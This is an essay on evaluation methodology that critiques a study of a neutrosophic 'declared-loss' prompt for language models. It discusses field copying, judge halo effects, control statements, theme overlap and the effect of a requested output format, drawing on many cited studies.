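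The text the model writes before field I complicates this. T comes first in S4, and in a repeat where T is low, the model may go on to write both a higher I and a higher severity. If the model reasons in writing before it fills in the form, there are more opportunities for such effects. For example, a passage concluding that nothing could settle the question would raise both fields in that repeat. The common cause would then be an assessment, but one the model made during that run. An evaluator can check for this by saving any reasoning text and comparing only repeats with the same T.

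### Three designs

The most direct remedy is to ask for one field per conversation, but then the answers no longer come in pairs. The third repeat of I, for example, isn't paired with any of the severities, so the evaluator can't compute a within-cell correlation and has to correlate the averages for different statements instead. Mason's five statements would give five points per model, so the design needs many more statements. It also needs a new definition of the losses, since S4 defines them partly by reference to I.

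Separate conversations remove the question about indeterminacy as well as the written number, and merely reading that question may change how a model rates severity. An intermediate condition, in which the model reads the full S4 definitions but the form asks only for the losses, can separate the two effects. Any difference from the full form comes from the scores the model wrote, while any difference from the single question comes from the surrounding instructions.

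The evaluator can also keep one conversation and randomise the order of the fields, but must shuffle the schema as well as the prompt. Putting the losses first doesn't prevent copying, since the model can then choose an I to match their severities. But the first field cannot depend on values the model hasn't written yet. If the severities have the same average and spread whether they come first or last, the written I has little effect on them. If the model copies from I, the severities that follow it take on some of its chance variation, and their variance within a cell grows by $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$.

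The strongest design replaces the written number and checks whether the severity follows it. For S4 this is a proposal, which could work like this:

1. Collect 30 ordinary answers in a cell and note which values of I occur.
2. Take one answer up to the I field, keep its T, and insert one of those values at random.
3. Have the model continue from the altered text 50 times for each value.
4. Fit a line to the worst severity against the inserted value. The slope estimates $b$.

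The weights of the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models Mason used are public, so an experimenter can control the text completely for three of the five models. Values the model has produced are safer to use than extreme ones, because a model given I=0.1 next to the statement about the stars may treat the number as a mistake and write losses that contradict it.

The slope $b$ also shows how much of the correlation copying can explain. Copying alone would produce a within-cell correlation of $b$ times the standard deviation of I, divided by the standard deviation of severity. If $b$ is 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.1, the result is 0.25. If I and severity correlated at 0.6 across ordinary repeats, most of that correlation would have to come from the text before I.

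| Design | If there is only copying | If there is only a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One field per conversation | The correlation between statements disappears | The correlation between statements remains |
| Random field order | A field's spread depends on its position | A field's spread is the same in every position |
| Written I replaced | Severity follows the inserted value | Severity ignores the inserted value |

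*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the replacement design, except that the inserted number is presented as an earlier judgement and not as a field the model has just written. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower with this note than without it. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B.

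The note also contained an attempt number and the word "revision", so the drop can't be attributed to the prior score alone. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined token probabilities and found that adding the note changed the scores considerably, while varying the prior score within its range changed them little further. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. If models treat their own I in the same way, responding only to whether it is low or high, a slope estimated over a narrow range would understate their dependence on it. The experimenter should therefore also try a few widely spaced values, even though the model may reject them.

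Warning the model to disregard the note did not reduce the effect on the model and task tested. Telling a model to fill in each field independently is therefore a poor substitute for asking for each field in a separate conversation.

### Judges that score several criteria at once

Researchers who use language models as judges must also choose between asking for all ratings at once and asking for each separately. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Its ratings for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

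This correlation is across summaries, so a common impression of each summary could have produced some of it. But 0.979 is hard to explain that way, because chance variation limits how strongly two separate assessments can correlate. If $r_{xx}$ is the correlation between two independent ratings of the same thing on one criterion, and $r_{yy}$ the same for the other criterion, then

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

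unless the two ratings share their errors. Ratings that correlate at 0.8 with their own repeats cannot correlate above 0.8 with each other. In the same study, repeated GPT-4 ratings agreed at only 0.587 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Alpha isn't a correlation, and the sampling settings may have differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, two fields in one answer apparently agreed far better than one field did with itself across answers, which is what copying would produce.

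Stureborg and colleagues also moved the coherence rating to different positions in GPT-3.5's output. The rating's rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.400 when it came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The decline is modest and not quite steady, but it suggests that the earlier ratings influenced the later ones.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a more recent paper, compares joint and separate scoring directly. It had six cheaper models score each of an essay's five competencies in its own call. The halo fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that writing the scores together produced about half of the halo. Copying cannot explain the remaining 0.16, because the model could not see its other scores when it gave each one. The remainder may come from a general impression that the model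 forms each time it reads the essay, or from real differences between essays that the statistical adjustment failed to remove.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how often a verdict changes when the judge also sees other criteria. The researchers compare a criterion alone with the same criterion in a full list, a small list with a larger one, and different orders of one list. They also add criteria from unrelated conversations. On medical conversations with at most ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave identical sets of verdicts in only 36 percent of cases when it judged the criteria together and separately. Repeats of the same request agreed at 0.98 or better, so random variation does not explain the differences.

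Single verdicts matched 88.7 percent of the time, so the 36 percent is better than it sounds. If each verdict changed independently, all ten would match in about 30 percent of cases. On scales from 1 to 5, 70.1 percent of scores matched. These figures show that judging criteria together changes the judgements, but not that it makes them more alike. They also combine the effect of reading other criteria with that of writing other verdicts, which the intermediate condition described above would separate.

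Other studies do report that joint scoring makes judgements more alike. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) lists this among the biases that rubrics introduce. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it compared two responses on all criteria in one pass, even with instructions to treat each criterion separately. The researchers attribute the drop to token-by-token generation, which makes the model more likely to pick the same response on every criterion.

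However, halo does not necessarily ruin a judge's accuracy. The main conclusions of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* about accuracy, shared errors and cost held whether the language models read a whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. Joint scoring is cheaper and may be acceptable to an evaluator who only needs usable scores. But it changes the correlation between scores, so an evaluator who wants to interpret that correlation cannot use it.

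### Self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations

The largest test of separate elicitation among these studies concerns self-reports and behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to act and then observed what they did, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In the same conversation, as with I and severity, the first output may influence the second simply because it is already in the context.

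The four tasks were:

- risk-taking, in a card game where the player decides how many cards to turn over;
- sycophancy, in a setting based on Asch's experiments on conformity to a majority;
- honesty, measured by how well the model's stated confidence is calibrated over two stages;
- implicit bias, measured by stereotyped associations in six domains.

The questionnaire came from the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory that predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they perceive, their sense of control, and their intention. Its items concern one specific action, such as turning over cards carefully in this game. The models received no instruction to act consistently with their answers.

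Separate conversations raise the pairing problem again, which Kocielnik and colleagues solved by matching conditions. They ran each model at three temperatures, with three random seeds, three system prompts and two variants of the questionnaire for each task, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per model and task, which they correlated within each model.

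In a shared conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 over the three tasks that involve deliberate choice (all except implicit bias). That is close to what studies of people find for intentions and actions. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the same three tasks. The next table compares shared and separate conversations. It uses the scale that predicted each task best, so its figures for shared conversations average more than 0.40. The last two columns show each measure's correlation with itself across the two conditions.

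| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The correlation for honesty mostly remained, while the one for sycophancy disappeared. The correlation for the card game was already weak, and its drop was within the margin of error. For implicit bias, the correlation stayed strong but with the opposite sign. When a model reported a firmer intention to avoid bias, its associations were more stereotyped. Such a self-report does predict behaviour, but in the opposite direction from what it states.

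Kocielnik and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In *common-cause coupling*, a stable property of the model, such as a result of its training, shapes both the self-report and the behaviour. The correlation then survives in separate conversations, as it did for implicit bias and largely for honesty. In *context priming*, the correlation exists only while the self-report is still in the conversation. Sycophancy fits context priming well. The models' self-reports were fairly stable between the two conditions, but their behaviour was not. Qwen 235B's sycophantic behaviour reversed, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two conditions.

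The experiment does not show which part of the earlier conversation primed the model. Starting a new conversation removes both the questionnaire and the model's answers, and the researchers note that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. The questions alone might therefore have shifted the behaviour. Keeping the questionnaire but replacing the answers would settle this, by the same logic as replacing the written I.

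The evidence for a common cause also comes from few models. Across all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Claude's fell slightly, from 0.75 in the shared conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66, so a shared conversation can also hide a link. Qwen 235B's correlation was nearly as high as Claude's in the shared conversation, at 0.72, but fell to −0.14 in separate ones. Kocielnik and colleagues call the case for honesty provisional because the design of that task ruled out one of their checks.

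They then gave the models characters to play, to see whether a stable identity would restore the missing correlations. The characters changed how the models described themselves more than how they behaved. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75 percent of the combinations of model and task, but none of the collapsed correlations recovered, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

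Given these results, I and severity in S4 might hold up when asked for separately, as honesty did, or they might not, as with sycophancy. The outcome could also differ between Claude and Qwen.

### The Pinocchio Inventory

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) present the Pinocchio Inventory, a questionnaire for language models that they designed from the start around separate elicitation. Its results are strikingly orderly. It has two scales of 24 items each. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and dubious ambitions, which developers train assistants to disclaim. Scale B covers warmth, absorption, meaning and inner dialogue, which developers train assistants to affirm.

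Each item goes into its own context window, so the model never sees its other answers. The researchers also wrote three forms of the questionnaire that share no text. One uses the original items from human questionnaires, another paraphrases them and uses a uniform seven-point scale, and the third expresses the same themes through different examples. They gave all three to 41 models. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 between forms, while scores on different scales correlated at 0.27.

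The comparison follows the multitrait-multimethod logic that Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959, in which a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares the correlations. Two scales in three forms give six scores per model and 15 correlations, six between different forms of the same scale and nine between different scales. If the answers depended mainly on the wording or the response format, scores from the same form would correlate regardless of which trait they were meant to measure. Here, the scores for each trait agreed across forms and stayed distinct from those for the other trait, as expected if the answers depend on the traits.

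Mason's correlation lacks both halves of this comparison. I and severity come from a single answer to a single form, so their correlation may reflect the form rather than a shared assessment. A stronger test would ask about indeterminacy in three wordings and about an unrelated quality, such as the statement's familiarity, in three more, each in its own conversation. The indeterminacy ratings should then agree with each other but not with the familiarity ratings.

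Copying cannot explain the 0.84 correlation, and the scores were stable over time, correlating at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier. But each point in these correlations is one model, so they show that models differ from each other in consistent ways. A trained style of self-description would produce that too. If one developer trains its assistant to speak warmly about itself and another trains its assistant to deny any feelings, the two assistants will differ on every form of the questionnaire, in every context window.

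Plisiecki and colleagues argue that this is largely what the scales measure. They compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Scale B, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in 62 of the 67, by an average of 0.20, and it rose at all 11 organisations in the sample. Scale A changed by only 0.04 on average, but changes in individual models ranged from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.41. Post-training also partly creates the separation between the scales, since A and B are entangled in the models before it.

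A further comparison supports their reading. The quarter of models with the lowest scores on A endorsed statements of distress at 0.19 when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The quarter with the highest scores barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The low-scoring models can evidently endorse such statements, but do so less often when answering as themselves. Wording also matters, because items on scale B no longer fitted the scale when the researchers rewrote them in functional terms beginning "I process".

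Asking for each field separately rules out copying but leaves at least two other explanations. The fields may report some state of the model, or training may have given the model a consistent way of answering such questions. The second possibility matters less for Mason's statements than for questions about feelings, because a fixed style cannot easily explain why a model rates a statement about whether the number of stars is odd or even differently from "2+2=4". It could explain why one model rates everything as more indeterminate than another does.

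### When the answers agree too well

Fields can agree more than the subject matter justifies, although evaluators often treat more agreement as better. Researchers who use language models to stand in for survey respondents can check for excess agreement by comparing the models' answers with those of real people.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work, with 68 items in 12 subscales. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and position, and had the models answer as each person would. Their follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), extended the comparison to 47 models. The average correlation between two survey items was 0.36 for the median model, compared with 0.22 for all 263 employees and 0.25 for the 100 whose profiles the models received. The average was above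 0.25 for 42 of the 47 models.

A narrower range of answers may explain part of this. The answers within one simulated person had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for real people. In statistics textbooks, restricting the range usually *lowers* a correlation, because it removes extreme cases. Here the narrowing occurs within each respondent, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose each answer is a respondent's general level plus a deviation for the item. If the levels have variance $P$ and the deviations have variance $W$, two items correlate at

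$$r = \frac{P}{P+W}$$

A correlation of 0.22 means $W$ is about 3.5 times $P$. Reducing the standard deviation within respondents from 1.19 to 0.79 multiplies $W$ by 0.44, which would raise the correlation to 0.39 if $P$ stayed the same. This is a rough illustration, since the models may also have reduced the differences between respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė document the narrow range but don't show that it caused the higher correlations.

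A lack of human error cannot fully explain the models' higher correlations, though it could account for some of the difference harmlessly. People misread items and lose concentration, which weakens the correlations between their answers, so a simulation without this noise would look more coherent than real data. The first study also divided the correlation between items of different subscales by the correlation between items of the same subscale. Noise lowers both about equally, so it should largely cancel out. The usual limit for this ratio is 0.85, above which two subscales are too similar to count as measuring different things. The ratio exceeded this limit for 33 percent of subscale pairs in the real employees' answers and for 67 percent on average in the models' answers, which suggests that the models merged attitudes that people keep apart.

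Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė offer two hypotheses about the cause. A model may reduce the profile to one general trait, such as "hardworking", and answer every item accordingly (a common cause), or it may settle on a number early in the form and reuse it for items with similar wording (copying). They also split the survey into 3 or 12 separate calls, which changed the answers noticeably, but they calculated the ratios only for the single call. They prefer the single call because they regard the change as a loss of consistency in the simulated person. But if the consistency came from reusing earlier numbers, losing it would be an improvement.

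Some evidence comes from decision models, which return a separate probability distribution for each item and write no text, so they have no earlier answers to copy. For 14 such models, the median correlation between items was 0.28, much closer to the human figure of 0.25. But they distinguished less clearly between subscales. Among all 263 people, items in the same subscale correlated more strongly than items in different subscales by 0.16, and this difference was smaller for 13 of the 14 models.

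Only GPT-6 Luna was available both as a text generator and as a decision model. Its average correlation was almost the same in both versions (0.24 and 0.23), but the margin between subscales fell from 0.16 in the text generator to 0.04 in the decision model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that both versions use the same weights, and the prompts also differed. If the comparison is fair, access to its earlier answers did little to make the model more coherent overall, but may have helped it keep the subscales distinct.

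*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of excess coherence without copying. The researchers gave models the answers of 816 people to a 20-item personality test and asked for each person's answers to nine other questionnaires. The correlations between traits in the models' answers had the same pattern as in the human data but were stronger. For Gemini 2.5, the slope of the model's correlations against the human ones was 1.42, and it was still 1.42 when the researchers asked for every item individually.

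The model based everything it produced for a person on the same 20 answers, so those outputs had a common cause. The models' reasoning suggests that they first condensed the 20 answers into a short personality description and then answered from that. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models behave like idealised participants, free of the noise in human answers. If noise were the only difference, a slope of 1.42 would mean that the human scales had an average reliability of about 1/1.42, or 0.70, which is plausible for short questionnaires.

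Excess coherence can thus remain even when an evaluator asks for each field separately, and the evaluator needs a standard for how strongly the fields should correlate. Mason's study has no human ratings to provide one. Asking a few hundred people to fill in the S4 form for the same statements would show whether 0.78 is an unusual correlation between indeterminacy and the worst severity, or one that careful readers of the form would also produce.

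## Control statements and changed prompts

Mason's other three tests change the statement or the prompt, rather than correlating fields, and check whether the answers change as they would if they came from a real assessment. Such tests need a comparison showing what the answers would look like without an assessment, and only the first test has one.

### The tautology control

The declared-loss prompt (S4) requires models to state at least one limitation, so it might create the uncertainty it is meant to measure. To test this, Mason gave S4 to three models with three tautologies, such as "2+2=4", which involve no uncertainty. Each model assessed each tautology three times, for a total of 27 calls.

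| Average per answer | Uncertain statements | Tautologies |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminacy (I) | 0.739 | 0.031 |
| Severity of the worst loss | 0.740 | 0.101 |
| Number of losses | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Indeterminacy was about 24 times lower for the tautologies, and the worst severity was about 7 times lower. These differences rule out blind compliance, in which a model fills in the form without using the statement. The small sample matters little because, under blind compliance, a model's answers would come from the same distribution whatever the statement, so each repeat counts as separate evidence.

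A model that reads the statement but fills each field independently would also pass, since both numbers should be low for a statement as certain as "2+2=4".

The number of losses fell by only a third. The prompt requires one loss, but the models listed two on average even when there was nothing to declare. The length of the list therefore seems to depend more on the form than on the statement, while the severities depend mostly on the statement. An evaluator who measured uncertainty by the number of losses would rate a tautology two thirds as uncertain as the other statements.

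Requests for faults can do more harm when the form has no severity scale. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models judge whether programs met a written requirement, using more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for a corrected program if the answer was no. The more detailed prompts led the models to find more non-existent faults in correct programs. S4 does less harm because a model can assign a severity near zero to the limitation it has to name.

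The control would be stronger if it also included false statements. All three tautologies are true, so the test doesn't show whether the value of I fell because the statements are certain or because they are true. Under S1, T and I move in opposite directions even for the same statement, so a model might lower I whenever it raises T. The statement "2+2=5" would separate the two explanations, since it should get an I near 0 and an F near 1.

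Tautologies also differ from Mason's five statements in topic and style, so a model can pass by recognising a textbook example. An evaluator could instead keep the topic and remove the uncertainty. "The number of stars in the universe is greater than ten" resembles the original statement about stars but is clearly true. If the value of I stayed high, the model would be responding to the topic rather than the claim.

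### Different words for different statements

In the wording comparison, Mason tested whether models reuse the same losses for every statement, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the losses for the paradox contain *self-reference*, *truth*, *logic* and *value*, and those for the stars contain *count*, *observation*, *universe* and *truth*. The lists share one word out of seven, so the index is 1/7, or 0.14. Mason found an index below 0.10 for every model.

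The low overlap rules out stock phrases, a form of blind compliance. It's harder to say whether it shows anything more, because Mason does not report how much repeated answers to the *same* statement overlap. An overlap of 0.07 between the stars and the paradox would be a large drop if two lists about the stars typically overlapped by 0.60, but if they overlapped by only 0.12, most of the difference would be ordinary variation in wording.

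Low overlap between repeats is quite possible. Suppose a model has a fixed stock of words for a statement and uses each with a probability of 0.3, independently, whenever it writes a list. Two lists about that statement would then have an expected index of roughly

$$\frac{0.3^2}{1-(1-0.3)^2} \approx 0.18$$

If the evaluator merges five lists, each word has an 83 percent chance of appearing at least once, and the index between two such merged lists rises to about 0.71. The baseline must therefore use the same number of answers as the comparison. Mason's data would allow this for each model, with 10 pairs of repeated answers about the paradox, 10 about the stars, and 25 with one answer about each.

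Echoing would lower the overlap between statements even further, because Mistral's losses repeated words from both the paradox and the statement about the stars, which have no content words in common. Suppose two lists of ten words share two words, giving an index of 2/18, or 0.11. If four words in each list come from its statement, removing them leaves two shared words out of ten distinct words, and the index rises to 0.20.

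Two papers give direct evidence that models favour words they have just read. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions after a piece of distracting text. The models gave higher probabilities to the words in that text, even when it was a single random word. These probabilities could rise 10-fold to 100-fold, though they usually started below one in a thousand. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same effect for whole sentences. For example, reading "Paris is part of France" makes a model more likely to repeat that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in.

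Those models are older or smaller than Mason's, so the effect may be weaker in his data. It would also work in both directions, because the words of S4 itself, such as "truth" and "evaluate", precede every answer, and repeating them would raise the overlap between statements. An evaluator should remove the words of both the statement and the prompt before calculating the index.

A dispute about creative writing shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, across repeats and across models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The original study measured cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when an embedding model places two texts in nearly the same direction and near 0 when they have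 little in common. It counted two answers to the same request as convergent if their similarity was above 0.8. Its baseline was pairs of answers to *different* requests, which have a median similarity of about 0.11.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but much of the apparent effect came from the shared request.

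The rise from 0.11 to about 0.70 also matters for Mason's comparison. Answers to different requests look very different mainly because their topics differ. Two answers to different requests were hardly more alike when they came from the same model (0.111) than when they came from different models (0.109). Cosine similarity and the Jaccard index are different measures, so the figures can't be compared directly, but the difference in topic alone could also explain Mason's low overlap.

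### Themes that every model mentions

Mason also grouped the losses into themes, which avoids some problems with counting words. For example, "limits of observation" and "what astronomers can observe" count as one theme, even though they share few words. Eight themes appeared in all the models, but the overlap of themes between statements was 0.000.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because it depends on how narrow the themes are. A theme such as self-reference can hardly apply to the number of stars, but "no available method settles the question" could apply to both. The number of themes also depends on the grouping method. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied several clustering methods to metaphors on 12 topics, one found 22 to 41 clusters per topic and another found 6 to 17 in the same answers.

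The agreement between models is good evidence that they did not invent the losses at random, but it doesn't show that each model made its own assessment. Philosophers have long discussed the liar paradox in terms of self-reference, and any model trained on a large body of text will have learned the connection. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that different models sometimes produce identical phrases even when many answers would be acceptable.

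Human answers would provide a useful comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that prefer it may be reproducing human habits. They tried to collect human answers but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. For Mason's statements, a supervised group of philosophy students would probably name many of the same eight themes.

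### The plain request for limitations

In the last of the four tests, Mason removed the neutrosophic wording. The plainer prompt, S5, asked for the limitations in free text, without T, I, F or severities. Over 45 calls, all ten themes that Mason had taken from the S4 answers reappeared in every model and every repeat. Six new themes also appeared, including the ambiguity of language (42 percent of answers), pragmatic truth (22 percent) and the choice of logical framework.

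The null hypothesis is that the talk of independent truth, indeterminacy and falsity puts the themes into the models' answers. The result convincingly rejects this. Models can identify the liar paradox as self-referential without the vocabulary of neutrosophic logic.

Mason reports 100 percent overlap, but this is the share of S4 themes found under S5 and ignores the six themes added under S5. By the Jaccard index, which Mason uses to compare statements, the overlap is 10/16, or 0.63. Free text also allows longer answers than a list of short entries, and a longer answer is more likely to cover any given theme.

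Mason concludes that S4 is a "channel" and not a "source", because the assessment exists before the prompt format. The test supports part of this conclusion, that the themes don't depend on the neutrosophic wording. It cannot support the other part, that the model has already assessed the statement's limitations before anyone asks about them, because S5 also includes a request for them. Both prompts imply that the statement has limitations worth naming, and the model may start looking for them only in response to the request.

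*FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark for the effects of question wording, cites earlier findings that models tend to answer from a question's presuppositions without examining them. An informative ablation would therefore also remove the request for limitations. The evaluator could ask only "Is this statement true? Explain briefly" and count how often the ten themes appear. Asking for a summary of the statement instead would give the model even less reason to mention obstacles. Themes that appeared without the request would be much better evidence that S4 records something the model would have considered anyway.

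In the journal version of their study, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache claim only that their prompt elicits declared states that a probabilistic prompt suppresses. They say they don't regard hyper-truth as a latent variable inside the model.

The six extra themes are a problem for Mason's conclusion. If S4 only conveyed an existing assessment, it should convey these themes too. Mason replies that they are preconditions of the task, not limits on the evaluation. For example, once the meanings of "rain" and "tomorrow" are fixed, one can score the forecast without considering ambiguity. On this view, S4 correctly omits them.

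That distinction may be sensible, but Mason drew it after seeing which themes were missing. Mason treats the extra themes S5 produced as evidence that S4 filters correctly, though finding no extra themes would have counted as evidence that S4 was complete. Because either outcome would have counted as success, the test gives little support to either interpretation.

The distinction also fits the statements poorly. John's height is in the set because the meaning of "tall" is not fixed, so the ambiguity of language is the uncertainty under assessment. Mistral's S4 answers listed similar concerns, including the definition of "universe" for the stars and "Formal system dependency" for the paradox. The second looks very much like the choice of logical framework that Mason counts as absent from S4. Perhaps it was missed in the grouping, or it was too rare to become a reference theme. An evaluator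 could avoid the problem by writing down beforehand what makes a theme relevant, then having people sort the losses without knowing which prompt produced them.

### How a requested format changes content

S4 asks for JSON and S5 asks for free text, so the difference in format may also explain the missing themes. Asking for a format may narrow a model's answers, in which case S4 would lose the less common themes whether or not they matter.

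Tapan Parikh's *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* measured such an effect with simple questions. Each of 44 models answered 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree", four times with a single word and four times in JSON. Only the format instruction changed. When the models could pick any word, "serendipity" made up 41 percent of the plain answers and 64 percent of the JSON answers. The number of different words fell from 52 in the plain answers to 36 in JSON.

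The main measure was surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's probability among the other models' answers, which is higher for rarer answers. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, meaning the typical answer's probability rose from about 29 to 33 percent. The average effect was modest, and only six models changed significantly when tested individually, all towards more common answers.

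The effect depended on the format. XML lowered the surprisal by about as much as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the 31 prompts. Asking for the answer in square brackets raised it by 0.13 bits. Parikh suspects that training for tool use explains the difference, since developers train models to give answers in JSON and XML but mostly to read the other formats. Forcing the model to follow the schema during decoding lowered the surprisal by only another 0.03 bits, so the request caused most of the change.

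Some answers changed completely in JSON. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in 20 plain answers but named it in all 20 JSON answers. The format can therefore change what a model answers as well as how it presents the answer. The length instruction in the plain prompt can also change answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which supplied the plain answers, found that models asked to name a painter most often answered Picasso when limited to one word and Vincent van Gogh without the limit. For trees, the limit made almost no difference.

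Several studies have examined tasks with correct answers, unlike the special case of choosing a word from many equally good ones. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, for 72 combinations. Accuracy changed significantly in 39, and in 36 of these the request alone was enough to change it. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and enforcement lowered it by 1.6. Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy from the request, or even improved.

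Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found even less of an effect for GPT-4o. They tested JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks while also varying the instructions. Raw scores rose in some cases and fell in others, but the researchers found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. The format had an effect in two combinations at the 0.05 threshold and in three at 0.1. Chance alone would produce about 1.2 and 2.4, so the five positive results are weak evidence of any effect. The 43 negative results don't prove that format had no effect, since the test could miss large changes. On one task, for example, accuracy rose from 25 to 33 percent with JSON, but the test could not distinguish this from chance. Small models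 were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 combinations.

These accuracy studies apply only loosely to Mason's statements, most of which have no agreed score. A model can keep the same accuracy and still change which of several defensible answers it gives. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) is closer to Mason's task. In it, a model scored written forecasts from 0 to 2 on each of 60 patterns of reasoning. Dropping a requested one-sentence description, replacing the digits with words, or shuffling the patterns left 89.5 to 94.5 percent of the scores unchanged. When the model no longer had to repeat each pattern's name beside its score, the figure fell to 82.0 percent. Three possible values leave little room for scores to differ, but the result suggests that a format change need not disturb a well-defined judgement.

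Lee and colleagues also tried a method that would test Mason's claim about the channel more directly. The model first answered a prompt that didn't mention a format, and a second call converted the answer into the required structure. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and reduced it in two. For S4, the first call could ask for an assessment of the statement, and the second could turn that text into T, I, F and losses. If S4 only transmits an assessment, the scores and themes should match those from the direct prompt. The format in the second call would have to allow an empty list of losses, since otherwise the conversion could add some.

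### Lower variance in indeterminacy

Mason also cites the lower variance of I under S4, by a factor of 3 to 38, as evidence that declaring losses "anchors the scalar assessment rather than decorating it". This would mean that naming the obstacles makes the model's score more stable. Alternatively, a longer and stricter prompt may make answers more uniform, whatever the extra fields are about.

In S4, I comes before the losses, so the losses in an answer cannot anchor I unless the model drafts them in earlier reasoning. Otherwise, only the *request* for losses can anchor I, and that request comes with other changes, including the mention of epistemic honesty and the requirement to explain I.

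The averages from Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache give a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from mixing the three numeric prompts. For the stars, their average I was 0.865 under S1 and 0.482 under S2. Under S3, a model that rates odd and even equally likely gets an I of 1. If Mason's models averaged these three values, the differences between prompts would contribute a variance of about 0.048, or 43 percent of the 0.1112 that Mason reports. Comparing S4 with S1 alone would remove this problem, because both use the same three scores.

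Rounding probably matters too, since answers split evenly between 0.9 and 1 would have a variance of 0.0025, close to the 0.0029 for the stars under S4. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for their confidence from 0 to 100 use a few round numbers instead of the whole scale. When the researchers raised the lower end of the scale to 60, the models' answers still clustered near the top. A model may therefore repeat 0.9 only because it is a convenient number for "very uncertain", so a low variance doesn't show that the model has estimated indeterminacy precisely.

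Research on chat templates makes the second reading plausible. These templates mark which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same tasks both with the full template and as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. With the template, the model's next-token probabilities were also more concentrated early in the answer, so the answer's direction was settled sooner.

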